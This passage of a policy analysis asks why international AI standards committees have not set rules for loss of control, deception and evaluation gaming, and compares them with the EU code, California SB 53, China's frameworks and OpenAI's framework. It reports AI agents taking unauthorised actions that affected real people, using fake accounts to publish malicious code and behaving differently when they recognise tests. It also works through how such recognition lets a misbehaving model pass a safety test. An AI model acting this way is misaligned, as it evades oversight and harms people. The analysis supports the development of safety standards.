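Companies changed their own practices within weeks. Anthropic set requirements that outside testers must meet before running its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI complained that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, testing or use, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*. It promised its own framework within weeks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*, and no national body has to approve such a framework.

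Formal standards bodies cannot act this quickly. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 nine days before OpenAI's July disclosure, too early for the text to reflect it. If a country had sent SC 42 a proposal on the day of the disclosure, the usual 12-week ballot would have run into October, and drafting would have started only after that. So if no standard on escaped agents is finished by the end of 2026, that would not count against the view that standards follow harm. A fairer test would be whether new proposals are made or projects already under way are changed.

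SC 42 had several suitable projects before these incidents became public. In November 2025, ETUC listed a reporting framework for AI incidents (ISO/IEC 25870), a specification on red-teaming, and guidance on human oversight that had reached its final ballot. The committee also planned to add terms for AI agents to two of its basic standards. This early work counts against the strictest version of the view, in which a committee does nothing until harm has occurred. It also means that publishing these documents will not by itself be evidence that the committee responded to the events of 2026.

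The reporting framework may offer the clearest evidence of whether these incidents influence standards. If its drafters add a category for systems that exceed their permissions or coordinate to cheat during a test, the incidents probably influenced them. If the categories cover only harm from products already in use, a company could follow the framework without reporting any of the cases described here.

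JTC 21 has less room to respond. The incidents involved general-purpose models during testing, so they fall outside the Commission's request, and any proposal about them would be subject to the September 2025 pause while it lasts. The Commission could issue a new request under Article 40. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission's October 2026 reform would also allow wider use of outside technical specifications under certain conditions and let other standards developers contribute. European regulators might then be able to use another organization's test for escaping agents.

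## The view that the science is not ready to be standardised

If a country did ask SC 42 for a standard in response to the incidents of 2026, the drafters would have to tell an auditor what to look for, how to test for it and which results count as a failure. A fourth explanation for the gap is that nobody can yet do this for loss of control or deception, and that committees are right not to pretend they can. ISO and IEC want standards to rest on consolidated science and experience. A premature test could also do harm, because a company whose model passed it could reassure customers with a certificate that meant little.

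### What a requirement needs

A standard for the emergency stop on a conveyor belt could define "stopped" as no movement of the belt, require a test in which the button is pressed under full load, and set a limit of two seconds. Two laboratories that followed these instructions should reach the same verdict. The requirement works because it has a stable definition, a repeatable test and a pass mark.

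Loss of control still lacks an agreed definition. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, treats it as a spectrum, so a committee that took this view would have to choose where on the spectrum a failure begins. For AI agents that work inside the company developing them, Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to code, infrastructure or tests in time to prevent serious harm. This definition is more practical than most, but two auditors could still disagree about which harms are serious and how much time is enough.

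Tests of AI models are also hard to repeat. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues report that small differences in prompts or set-up can change the results considerably. A tester may also underestimate a model's abilities by giving it less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than it will have in use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, adds in *Best Practice* (2026), its guide for outside testers, that a model's answers vary even when the tester sets its randomness to zero. Companies that host the same model may serve versions with materially different abilities.

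Pass marks are easier to find in older industries. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, and it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. For this review, METR had far more non-public data than a certification auditor would normally see.

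Testing a model for deception is harder than testing whether a conveyor belt stops, because the model, unlike the belt, may change its behaviour when it recognises a test. Laboratory experiments have shown models doing this.

### Which problems are scientific

In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues published a paper listing 39 open problems across each stage of risk management, from planning to reducing risks. They attribute about a fifth of these to missing scientific or technical consensus, nearly half to conflicts with established risk management, and about a third to poor implementation of what people already agree on.

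Strictly, only a lack of consensus is a reason to wait for more research. When AI practice conflicts with established methods, someone has to work out how to adapt one to the other, and standards committees regularly do this. Poor implementation is a reason to write a standard. Ziosi and colleagues list standards bodies or their experts among those who should work on about a dozen of the problems.

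These proportions are only a rough guide to the importance of each cause. The list is not exhaustive, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area may have few listed problems because researchers understand it poorly. The problems they attribute to missing consensus also include some that matter greatly for deception, such as how to keep tests valid as models become more capable and how to infer real-world behaviour from test results.

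The paper's findings on three stages bear most directly on loss of control. When **identifying risks**, engineers usually start from past accidents and structured questions. Public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent cases that attracted attention, and they cannot include events that have never happened. In a hazard and operability study, a common technique, a team goes through a process and asks what would happen if there were "more", "less" or "no" of something, such as pressure in a pipe. This suits systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, which frontier AI often lacks. Lists of known AI risks help, but they can seem complete when they are not. Ziosi and colleagues mostly treat these difficulties as conflicts with established methods.

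**Estimating likelihood** is a harder scientific problem. Nuclear engineers trace a possible accident's causes and consequences using data that AI developers lack. Experts can give estimates, but little research has established when these are reliable for frontier AI, and a precise figure could lead readers to overestimate how much is known. The EU's code of practice accepts qualitative scores such as "moderate" or "critical". A committee could adopt that format now, but two companies might use the same word for very different risks.

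**Deciding which risks to accept** raises both kinds of problem that a committee could work on now. Capability thresholds are hard to translate into the likelihood and severity of harm, partly because they don't account for who has access to a model and what defences exist. Ziosi and colleagues see this as a conflict with established practice, and companies' inconsistent use of thresholds as poor implementation. Under the EU's code, companies should also include a safety margin to allow for weak tests and later improvements in a model, but they often leave it out. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

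### How a deceptive model could pass

A made-up example shows how much test recognition could distort a pass mark. Suppose a standard requires a model to complete 3,000 trials without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass slightly less than 5% of the time, so a pass would normally support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. Let *n* be the number of trials, *q* the rate of misbehaviour in situations that seem real to the model, and *r* the share of tests it recognises. Then:

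Expected failures = *n* × *q* × (1 − *r*)

Chance of passing = [1 − *q* × (1 − *r*)]ⁿ

The model's behaviour in use is the same in every row of the table below. The last column gives the 95% upper confidence limit that a tester who knew *r* could put, after a clean run, on the rate of misbehaviour in situations that seem real to the model.

| Tests recognised | Expected failures | Chance of passing | Rate that a clean run could rule out |
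|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Less than 1 in a trillion | 0.1% |
| 50% | 15 | Less than 1 in a million | 0.2% |
| 90% | 3 | 5% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% | 10% |

A model that recognises no tests almost certainly fails, but one that recognises 99% of them passes about three times in four, even though it misbehaves in use ten times as often as the standard allows. In that case, only about 30 of the 3,000 trials show how the model behaves in real use.

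Partial recognition weakens the test less, at least when misbehaviour is this common, but rarer misbehaviour is easier to miss. A model that misbehaves in 1 of every 500 situations it believes are real is at twice the limit, yet it would pass 55% of the time if it recognised 90% of the tests.

A committee could respond by asking for more trials. If the model recognised 99% of trials as tests, 300,000 trials would restore the original level of assurance, but only if the tester knew the recognition rate. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that the model is equally likely to recognise each one. The trials with the most tempting opportunities to misbehave would otherwise be the most informative, but they may also be the most obviously artificial, and so the least useful.

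### How often models recognise tests

Anthropic publishes a related figure for its own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice the model made. The figure for earlier models was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

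For these figures, an automated investigator examined the model's internal activity as well as its words, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that signs of test awareness were connected to a specific choice or action. Unlike reading the output alone, this method can detect test awareness that the model never puts into words.

However, the 43% is not the value of *r* in the formula, because it leaves out cases in which the model recognised a test but did not act on it, and it applies to one kind of audit. If 43% were the right value, the model in the example would still fail about 17 times in 3,000 trials, and the test would catch it.

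The post also criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since a model might behave better because it thinks someone is checking, or more recklessly because it thinks nothing is real, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it published its malicious package.

Experts can also disagree about what a good result means. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, in which the model's unauthorised actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the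 models were aware of the test. A model could reach a pass mark for either reason, but only improved training would make it safer for users.

METR's reviewers had a similar concern about Anthropic's wider assessment that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the company's safeguards and training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

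This review is probably the most useful outside evidence for the view that the science is not ready. Reassurance that depends on models' limited ability will weaken as they improve, but a standard built on the same methods could keep passing them. However, the review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it is an expert judgement of the report's argument, not an independent test of the models.

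### What testing documents say about it

The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers evaluation gaming. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has nine countries and the EU as members. Under the guide, testers should report any sign the model gives that it has recognised the test, and discuss how it affects the results. They should not treat silence as proof that the model noticed nothing. Measuring unspoken recognition remains an open research problem.

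The guide also covers models that exploit flaws in a test, for example by searching for the answers online or deleting a check that their code has failed. It recommends cutting off internet access where the test does not need it, isolating the test environment, and using other AI models to scan transcripts for cheating, with people checking a sample of the findings.

The guide mainly concerns automatically graded tests of ability. It excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, the interpretation of results, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as scheming. A tester who reported that a model recognised every question, and discussed the problem, would have followed the guide, and nothing in it would make the result invalid.

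Much of the guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, NIST's guidance on evaluating models with benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks). The network takes three design principles from NIST: results should be comparable between models, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be under control. Realistic conditions make a test harder for a model to recognise but cost money, so the second and third principles can conflict. For agents, the guide refers testers to NIST and several other sources.

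Both documents are guidance. Their closest equivalent in the formal system is ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, the specification on testing language models that James Gealy edits. Singapore proposed it, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* gives a start date of 12 September 2025 and lists the work under a joint group of SC 42 and SC 7, the subcommittee for software and systems engineering. By June 2026, the group had prepared a working draft.

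ISO's published scope includes requirements as well as guidance. It covers red-teaming, documentation, and methods for analysing and interpreting results. A requirement to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested would fit well under interpretation, which the network's guide leaves out. But the scope is limited to systems that take a text prompt and return text, so an agent that moves through other companies' servers would probably need a different specification.

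### Standards without settled metrics

People who want standards on loss of control can reply that many standards work without an agreed measurement. The AI Standards Hub describes an ISO/IEC specification on the quality of AI systems that gives no exact metrics or thresholds because these vary between systems. Another specification, BSI's *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* (2025), tells testers to choose their methods based on the system's risks.

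Immature science may explain why no standard sets a pass mark for scheming, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. A committee can name scheming as a risk, or tell companies to consider it, without a metric. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, names bias without setting a numerical limit for it.

Other industries also have standard ways to manage risk when they don't know how likely an accident is. A chemical engineer can ask what would happen if a valve stuck open without knowing how often valves stick. IEC 31010, a general risk assessment standard, collects techniques of this kind and calls for independent reviewers to check the analysis. Aviation has incident reporting, which helps others correct a weakness before it causes more harm. Several industries also use safety cases, in which a company sets out a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular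 use.

Carlucci and colleagues tried such methods on loss of control. They first considered estimating its probability, as researchers have done for cyberattacks, but found that every step failed because there was no accepted way to break loss of control into stages, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no mature test of models' tendencies. They also rejected several traditional techniques that look for a broken part or a single triggering event, because people could lose control gradually while every part worked as designed.

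Researchers used three techniques for examining how people, software and rules interact to study an imaginary AI company whose coding agents can change its own systems. They assembled the company's safeguards from public documents, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The safeguards included monitoring, code review and access controls, but the researchers still found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the published arrangements.

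Some of the gaps were surprisingly ordinary. Under the documents, nobody was responsible for setting access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a system, or reporting incidents. One person or body had the authority to expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody had matching authority to reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues also questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with a fast-moving agent.

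Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may have filled these gaps internally, but the findings still suggest requirements that a committee could write now. A standard could require a developer to name a person who can restrict a model, give that person the information needed to decide, and run regular drills to check that the restriction takes effect in time. An auditor could check compliance by asking for the name and watching a drill, even if no reliable test for deception existed.

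Safety cases would address deception more directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a structure similar to a safety case. It argues through numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A standard could require this format so that reviewers can see which conclusions depend on tests that a model might have gamed.

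### Where these methods still need measurement

The testing problem recurs at a later stage in some of these methods. Carlucci and colleagues identify one hazard as safeguards that are too weak for the model's actual abilities, and derive the rule that safeguards must match or exceed those abilities "at all times". To check this, an auditor would need to know what the model can do, which a model could hide by deliberately performing badly in tests.

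The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw the system's boundaries differently and to find different hazards. They consider this normal and point out that the methods at least let others inspect those judgements. But a certification auditor could struggle to tell a defensible analysis from one written to avoid an inconvenient hazard.

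More fundamentally, Ziosi and colleagues note that safety cases suit mature technology and lose value when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case cannot rule out unknown dangers, so a long, well-organised one could create more confidence than the evidence justifies. METR raised a similar objection to Anthropic's report, but could do so only because Anthropic had written its argument down.

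Incident reporting also depends on a definition of an AI incident that companies have not yet agreed on. Harms that build up over months are difficult to record as one event. According to Ziosi and colleagues, few reported incidents lead to a visible correction. Successful deception is unlikely to be reported at all, because someone has to discover it first.

Independent review can help only if reviewers have enough access and freedom to criticise. Tests that use only a model's outputs miss risks that deeper access can reveal, but deeper access could expose trade secrets or make theft easier. Developers often choose and pay their own assessors, and the terms of a review can restrict what assessors publish. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's October review, although it redacted nothing and Jurkovic and colleagues kept their conclusions.

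Ziosi and colleagues find no consensus on how much access assessors should have, but they treat the independence of assessors as a matter of implementation. While researchers continue to work on detecting deception, a committee could therefore write rules on who selects the assessors, who pays them and who may block publication.

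## Rules that do name loss of control, and what they show about the causes

Between September 2024 and September 2025, a Chinese standards committee, the California legislature, Google DeepMind and a group of experts working for the European Commission all wrote rules that mention AI escaping human control or deceiving its developers. None needed the approval of the national bodies in SC 42 or JTC 21. They had access to the same science as those two committees, and they finished before the break-outs of July 2026. Their texts therefore offer a rough test of the four explanations.

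### What each explanation predicts

If the membership view is right, the content of a text should depend on who writes it, and people who study loss of control should address it when they write the rules. If the problem is corporate dominance, a text that companies don't control should also set firm pass marks, and a text that companies write alone should avoid loss of control or treat it vaguely.

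If the voting view is right, these risks should appear in any text that a minority cannot block, even if the authors stay the same. The best evidence for it would be a group that names loss of control in a document that needs no ballot but leaves it out of one that does.

If rule-makers wait for harm, their texts should start to address loss of control in July 2026, not before. An earlier rule would be evidence against this view, at least as a general account of how people write rules.

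Immature science differs from the other causes because no author could avoid it. Everyone writing in 2025 had the same unreliable tests. The cases can only show whether immature science is enough to keep a subject out of the rules. If it is, no rule would cover scheming or replication. If it only prevents measurement, rules would name these risks without setting pass marks.

### The EU code of practice

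The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The code of practice, finished in July 2025, is one way for them to show that they comply. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nine of them signed the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The nine include Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Marta Ziosi, who has compared company frameworks with ISO standards.

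Companies and other interested parties commented on each draft, and the chairs decided what to change. The chairs refined the measures in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, for example, after reviewing comments on the second draft. A company could argue against a clause on loss of control but could not vote it down.

The code makes loss of control one of four risks that signatories must assess for every model it covers, whatever else their own analysis finds. It lists self-replication, deception and "power-seeking behaviour" among the possible causes. Signatories must also consider whether a model can evade human oversight or recognise that someone is evaluating it.

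As well as naming the risks, the code requires developers to act on them in two provisions. Developers must test models with techniques that "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations", and the code gives sandbagging as its example. They must also protect against a model that tries to copy its own weights, for instance by running it in an isolated environment. None of the ISO standards examined earlier has an equivalent of either provision.

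The pass mark is weaker, because the developer sets it and justifies it to the Commission's AI Office. For each of the four risks, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin.

The drafters had considered setting performance indicators, but by March 2025 the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained none and advised readers not to expect any in the final version. Such indicators would probably have measured how well a company kept its commitments, not how deceptive a model could be. Even so, drafters with strong expertise in these risks, who did not need to win a ballot, left developers to set the numbers.

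Samwald and colleagues also handled scientific uncertainty differently from a standards committee when they wrote the code. They invoked the precautionary principle rather than waiting for consolidated science. They considered the principle particularly important where data are too poor for a complete assessment, so they treated weak evidence as a reason to include a risk.

The code's drafters took the subject partly from the AI Act, however. Recital 110, which the code cites, already mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves. The instructions JTC 21 received for high-risk systems contain nothing similar. Some of the difference between the code and JTC 21's standards may therefore come from what lawmakers asked for rather than from who wrote them or how.

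### California's Senate Bill 53

Legislators introduced *California Senate Bill 53* in January 2025, and it became law on 29 September. A quarter of legislators cannot normally defeat a bill, whereas a quarter of national bodies can defeat an international standard. The law binds companies whether or not they agree to it and carries civil penalties. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

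These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

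The deception clause comes closer than anything else in these laws to covering scheming, and it applies even if no one has been hurt. It excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, so laboratories need not report every experiment that succeeds in provoking it. But the law does not define when the risk has "materially" increased, and the developer has to make that judgement first.

The law doesn't mention replication or evaluation gaming. Its provision on unauthorised "exfiltration" might cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside server, but only if someone is injured or killed. The framework must separately cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight while the company uses it internally.

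Anthropic's four incidents from 2026 would probably not have triggered the reporting duty, because nobody was injured and the company found no attempt at concealment. California's legislators wrote about harms that had not yet happened, but most of what they required companies to report involves death or injury.

### China's frameworks and the standards that followed

China's case is especially useful because a standards committee wrote the framework that names the risk. The committee, TC260, sets national cybersecurity standards and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It published its first AI safety governance framework in September 2024. The framework included a scenario in which future AI obtains resources, replicates itself and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI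 escaping human control* (2026).

The committee expanded the scenario in version 2.0, published in September 2025. It warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and then begin "autonomously acquiring external resources, self-replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking external power" (translation from Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). A new governance principle calls for preventing loss of control.

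The framework also proposes that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that "circuit breakers and one-click control" be available in extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The regulator guided the project, with contributors from government-linked technical bodies, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards and regulations faster than the United States does.

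In April 2024 SAC, the Chinese national standards body to which TC260 belongs, submitted a proposal to SC 42 that left loss of control out of its list of generative AI risks. But five months later, TC260's first framework described self-replicating AI.

No disaster had occurred in between, and the science had changed little. The difference more likely comes from who wrote each document and for what purpose. The framework surveyed dangers for a regulator, while the proposal was meant to fill gaps in two ISO standards for ordinary organisations. SAC may also have expected foreign resistance, so this comparison does not entirely rule out that the prospect of a ballot influenced the proposal.

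TC260's later work is less encouraging. In January 2025 it mapped out the standards needed to carry out its first framework, and by October it had finished some of those on labelling AI-generated content. It issued an ethics guideline in May 2026. According to the official summary, in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), the guideline makes human control a minimum requirement and calls for service providers to have emergency intervention mechanisms. The summary does not mention replication or evaluation gaming.

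In July 2026 the committee issued a draft national standard that grades AI applications on five levels, from low to "extraordinarily major". The grade depends on how likely a risk is and how severe its impact would be, and it takes the system's autonomy into account. Such standards are usually recommended rather than mandatory, but regulators often use them to judge whether a company has complied with the law, according to China Briefing. A state-led safety benchmark from the same month addresses data leaks and false output (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

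So the dramatic scenario seems to become less prominent as the documents get closer to what an assessor could check. Immature science would explain this well, because an assessor can check for an emergency switch more easily than for a desire for power. Another possible explanation is that these documents cover applications, while the scenario concerns future frontier models.

Political priorities matter too. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes Chinese regulators as still concerned mainly with information security and politically sensitive content. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

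In May 2026 the internet regulator issued joint guidelines on AI agents that still list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times. TC260 had also produced a third version of its framework by September 2026.

### How two sets of rules shaped OpenAI's framework

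AI companies had written about deception before any of these laws required it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) covers "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. The company chose to include the subject, which counts against the idea that corporations always resist naming it. Because the commitment was voluntary, the company could also change it later.

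Legal rules have since influenced what companies publish. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, to satisfy both California's law and the EU code. It serves as the framework California's law requires and, in Europe, as the public summary of a fuller document. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's own approach to severe risks.

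OpenAI's definition of loss of control follows the EU code and California's Senate Bill 53 almost phrase by phrase. The inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" comes from the EU code, and "evading the controls of a model developer or user" closely follows Senate Bill 53. The rest of the definition covers autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which California lists as a separate kind of catastrophic incident.

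Some of the rules' content did not carry over into OpenAI's framework. The EU code includes self-replication among the possible causes of loss of control, but OpenAI's list includes self-improvement twice and omits replication. OpenAI also refers to more than 50 "fatalities", whereas California's threshold counts serious injuries as well. Both changes may be drafting errors, since the framework gives no reason for either.

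OpenAI then sorts models into three tiers, each combining the ability to work with the ability to deceive.

| Tier | Ability to work | Ability to deceive or evade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably, but below the level of expert humans | Deceives in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades detection by a variety of tests and by monitoring of its written reasoning |
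| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

Reaching Tier 2 or Tier 3 for loss of control does not automatically trigger a particular safeguard, a pause or a report. Under a general rule that covers all its risk categories, OpenAI will not deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is unacceptable, until it has reduced that risk sufficiently. Except for those covering AI self-improvement, OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and expects that they may change substantially.

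The EU code requires more than this, because a signatory's full framework must describe, at a high level, the safeguards the company would need at each tier. OpenAI may have described them in the version it gives the AI Office, but the public cannot tell from the summary whether the company responds when a model moves up a tier.

Evaluation gaming also makes the tiers hard to apply. A Tier 2 model can, by definition, evade a variety of tests, possibly including those meant to place it in Tier 2. Testers can instruct a model to escape detection and see whether it succeeds, but a model that deliberately underperformed would look like a Tier 1 model. As a precaution, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, but that helps only if testers doubt a reassuring result.

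The loss-of-control tiers have no rule for combining their conditions, so it is also unclear where to put a model that is excellent at hiding its actions but mediocre at long projects. For biological weapons, OpenAI joins the top tier's two conditions with "OR", so meeting either is enough.

The EU code and Senate Bill 53 clearly gave OpenAI a vocabulary and a reason to publish its framework. The framework is much weaker evidence that these rules changed how the company handles a deceptive model.

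### What a developer can cite when no standard exists

Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name any standard or define when industry has reached a consensus.

There is no standard on scheming for a company to cite, but a company can still satisfy the rule's wording. OpenAI states that its approach is informed by ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, "industry best practices" and METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, under which a company ties its safeguards to its models' capabilities. It also cites several security standards. The ISO and NIST documents support OpenAI's general risk process but do not specify how to test whether a model is deceiving its developer.

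For loss of control, then, developers have to rely largely on best practice, most of which the regulated companies create themselves. If they all ran only brief tests for deception, brief tests could become the consensus. The law limits this circularity somewhat by requiring large developers to explain their thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors, and by prohibiting materially false statements about them.

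California's law does not give developers the legal protection that they get in Europe by following a harmonised standard. The state may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as its own, and developers can then meet the state's incident-reporting rules by following that document. The law does not let the state designate an ISO standard in this way. State officials must consider international standards when they recommend updates to three of the law's definitions, but those definitions concern which models and developers the law covers.

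The EU code leaves a similar opening. Samwald and colleagues accept that a signatory might follow an international standard instead of the safety chapter where the two cover the same matters. Existing standards give signatories little to rely on for loss of control. A future standard on testing for deception could therefore be used in both jurisdictions even if neither government had asked for it.

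California is still deciding how closely to supervise companies' risk management. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes a law that relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The report identifies several early choices that will shape the system for years, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

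The level of detail is especially important here because, without a standard, two companies could describe their tests for deception so differently that an official could not compare them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, so weaknesses in California's model could spread.

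### How the explanations compare

The texts differ considerably in which risks they name, but none of them sets an external pass mark for deception.

| Text | Loss of control | Replication | Deception | Evaluation gaming | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Mandatory risk category | Named as a cause; protection against self-copying | Named as a cause | Tests must minimise deception, such as sandbagging | Developer's own tiers |
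| Senate Bill 53 | Named | Not named | Reportable in some cases | Not named | Developer's own thresholds |
| China's framework 2.0 | Named | Part of a future scenario | No provision reported | No provision reported | None reported |
| TC260's 2026 ethics guideline (official summary) | Human control as a minimum requirement | Not named | Not named | Not named | None |
| OpenAI's framework | Three tiers | Not named | Part of each tier | Part of the tiers | OpenAI's own judgement |

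**Immature science** alone cannot explain why formal standards leave these subjects out. In July 2025 the EU code named all four and required specific action on some of them, using research that was equally available to SC 42. The missing pass marks do fit that explanation, since rule-writers with very different interests all left them out. California's legislators set figures for computing power, revenue, deaths, damage and reporting deadlines, but none for how much deception is too much.

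Some laws and company policies name loss of control, but Apollo Research found no "actionable, shared understanding" of the term.

China's first framework, Google DeepMind's policy, the EU code and Senate Bill 53 all came before the incidents of July 2026, so the view that **rules follow harm** is a poor general explanation. It could still be right about standards committees, whose habits come from product safety, because none of these four documents was written under Guide 51.

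The **membership** explanation fits the cases better, particularly the version in which committees lack expertise. Researchers who study these risks wrote the EU code and included them. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which employ such researchers, also included the risks in their own rules. Corporate dominance is a less convincing explanation, because companies named the risks when they wrote rules alone, and because the EU code let developers set the pass marks even though independent experts wrote it. Dominance might still explain why OpenAI attached so few consequences to its tiers.

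**Voting** is harder to judge as a cause. The risks appeared in texts that no minority of countries could block, as we would expect if voting rules had kept them out elsewhere, but those texts also had different authors. NIST staff wrote the generative AI profile without a ballot that let a minority of countries block it and still left out scheming, replication and evaluation gaming, so removing the vote was evidently not enough to get these risks included.

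The cases suggest that it also matters whether somebody with authority asked for the subject to be covered, which none of the four views captures. The AI Act's recitals pointed the code's drafters towards problems of control, and China's internet regulator guided TC260. The Commission's request to JTC 21 did not mention the subject, and SC 42 waits for proposals from national bodies. A mandate isn't essential, since Google DeepMind covered the subject without one, but it may matter as much as expertise when a committee has more work than it can finish.

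These comparisons have serious limits. The texts date from different years, and the projects SC 42 added in 2025 are a fairer comparison with the EU code than the older ISO/IEC 42001. The rules are also written for different organizations. A code for a few frontier developers can require tests for sandbagging, but a management standard also has to suit a hospital that buys a scheduling tool.

The cases are also not independent of one another. OpenAI took its definition from the EU code and Senate Bill 53, and the code was itself written with existing international approaches in mind. Counting each text separately would therefore exaggerate the evidence, which amounts to perhaps three decisions to write about loss of control, in China, in Europe and among American companies and legislators. Expertise, political backing and freedom from an international ballot were all present in each, so the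 cases cannot establish which of these SC 42 lacks most.

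## Whether formal standards bodies should take these risks on now

SC 42 could start a project on loss of control as soon as enough of its national bodies voted for one, but people who work on AI policy disagree about whether it should. Some researchers would limit formal committees to well-understood problems and leave the newest problems to faster organisations. Others have already begun formal work on frontier AI. Microsoft and a committee of British MPs want governments to set the main requirements.

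### The case for leaving the frontier to faster bodies

Roberts and Ziosi begin with why companies follow standards. Some standards let products work together. Railways, for example, agree on a gauge because trains cannot use a line that changes width. Other standards limit the harm that one party's activity does to others, such as pollution. Most AI safety standards are of this second kind, and a developer can sell a model without following them. Companies therefore need an outside reason to adopt them, such as a law, a customer's demand or concern for their reputation.

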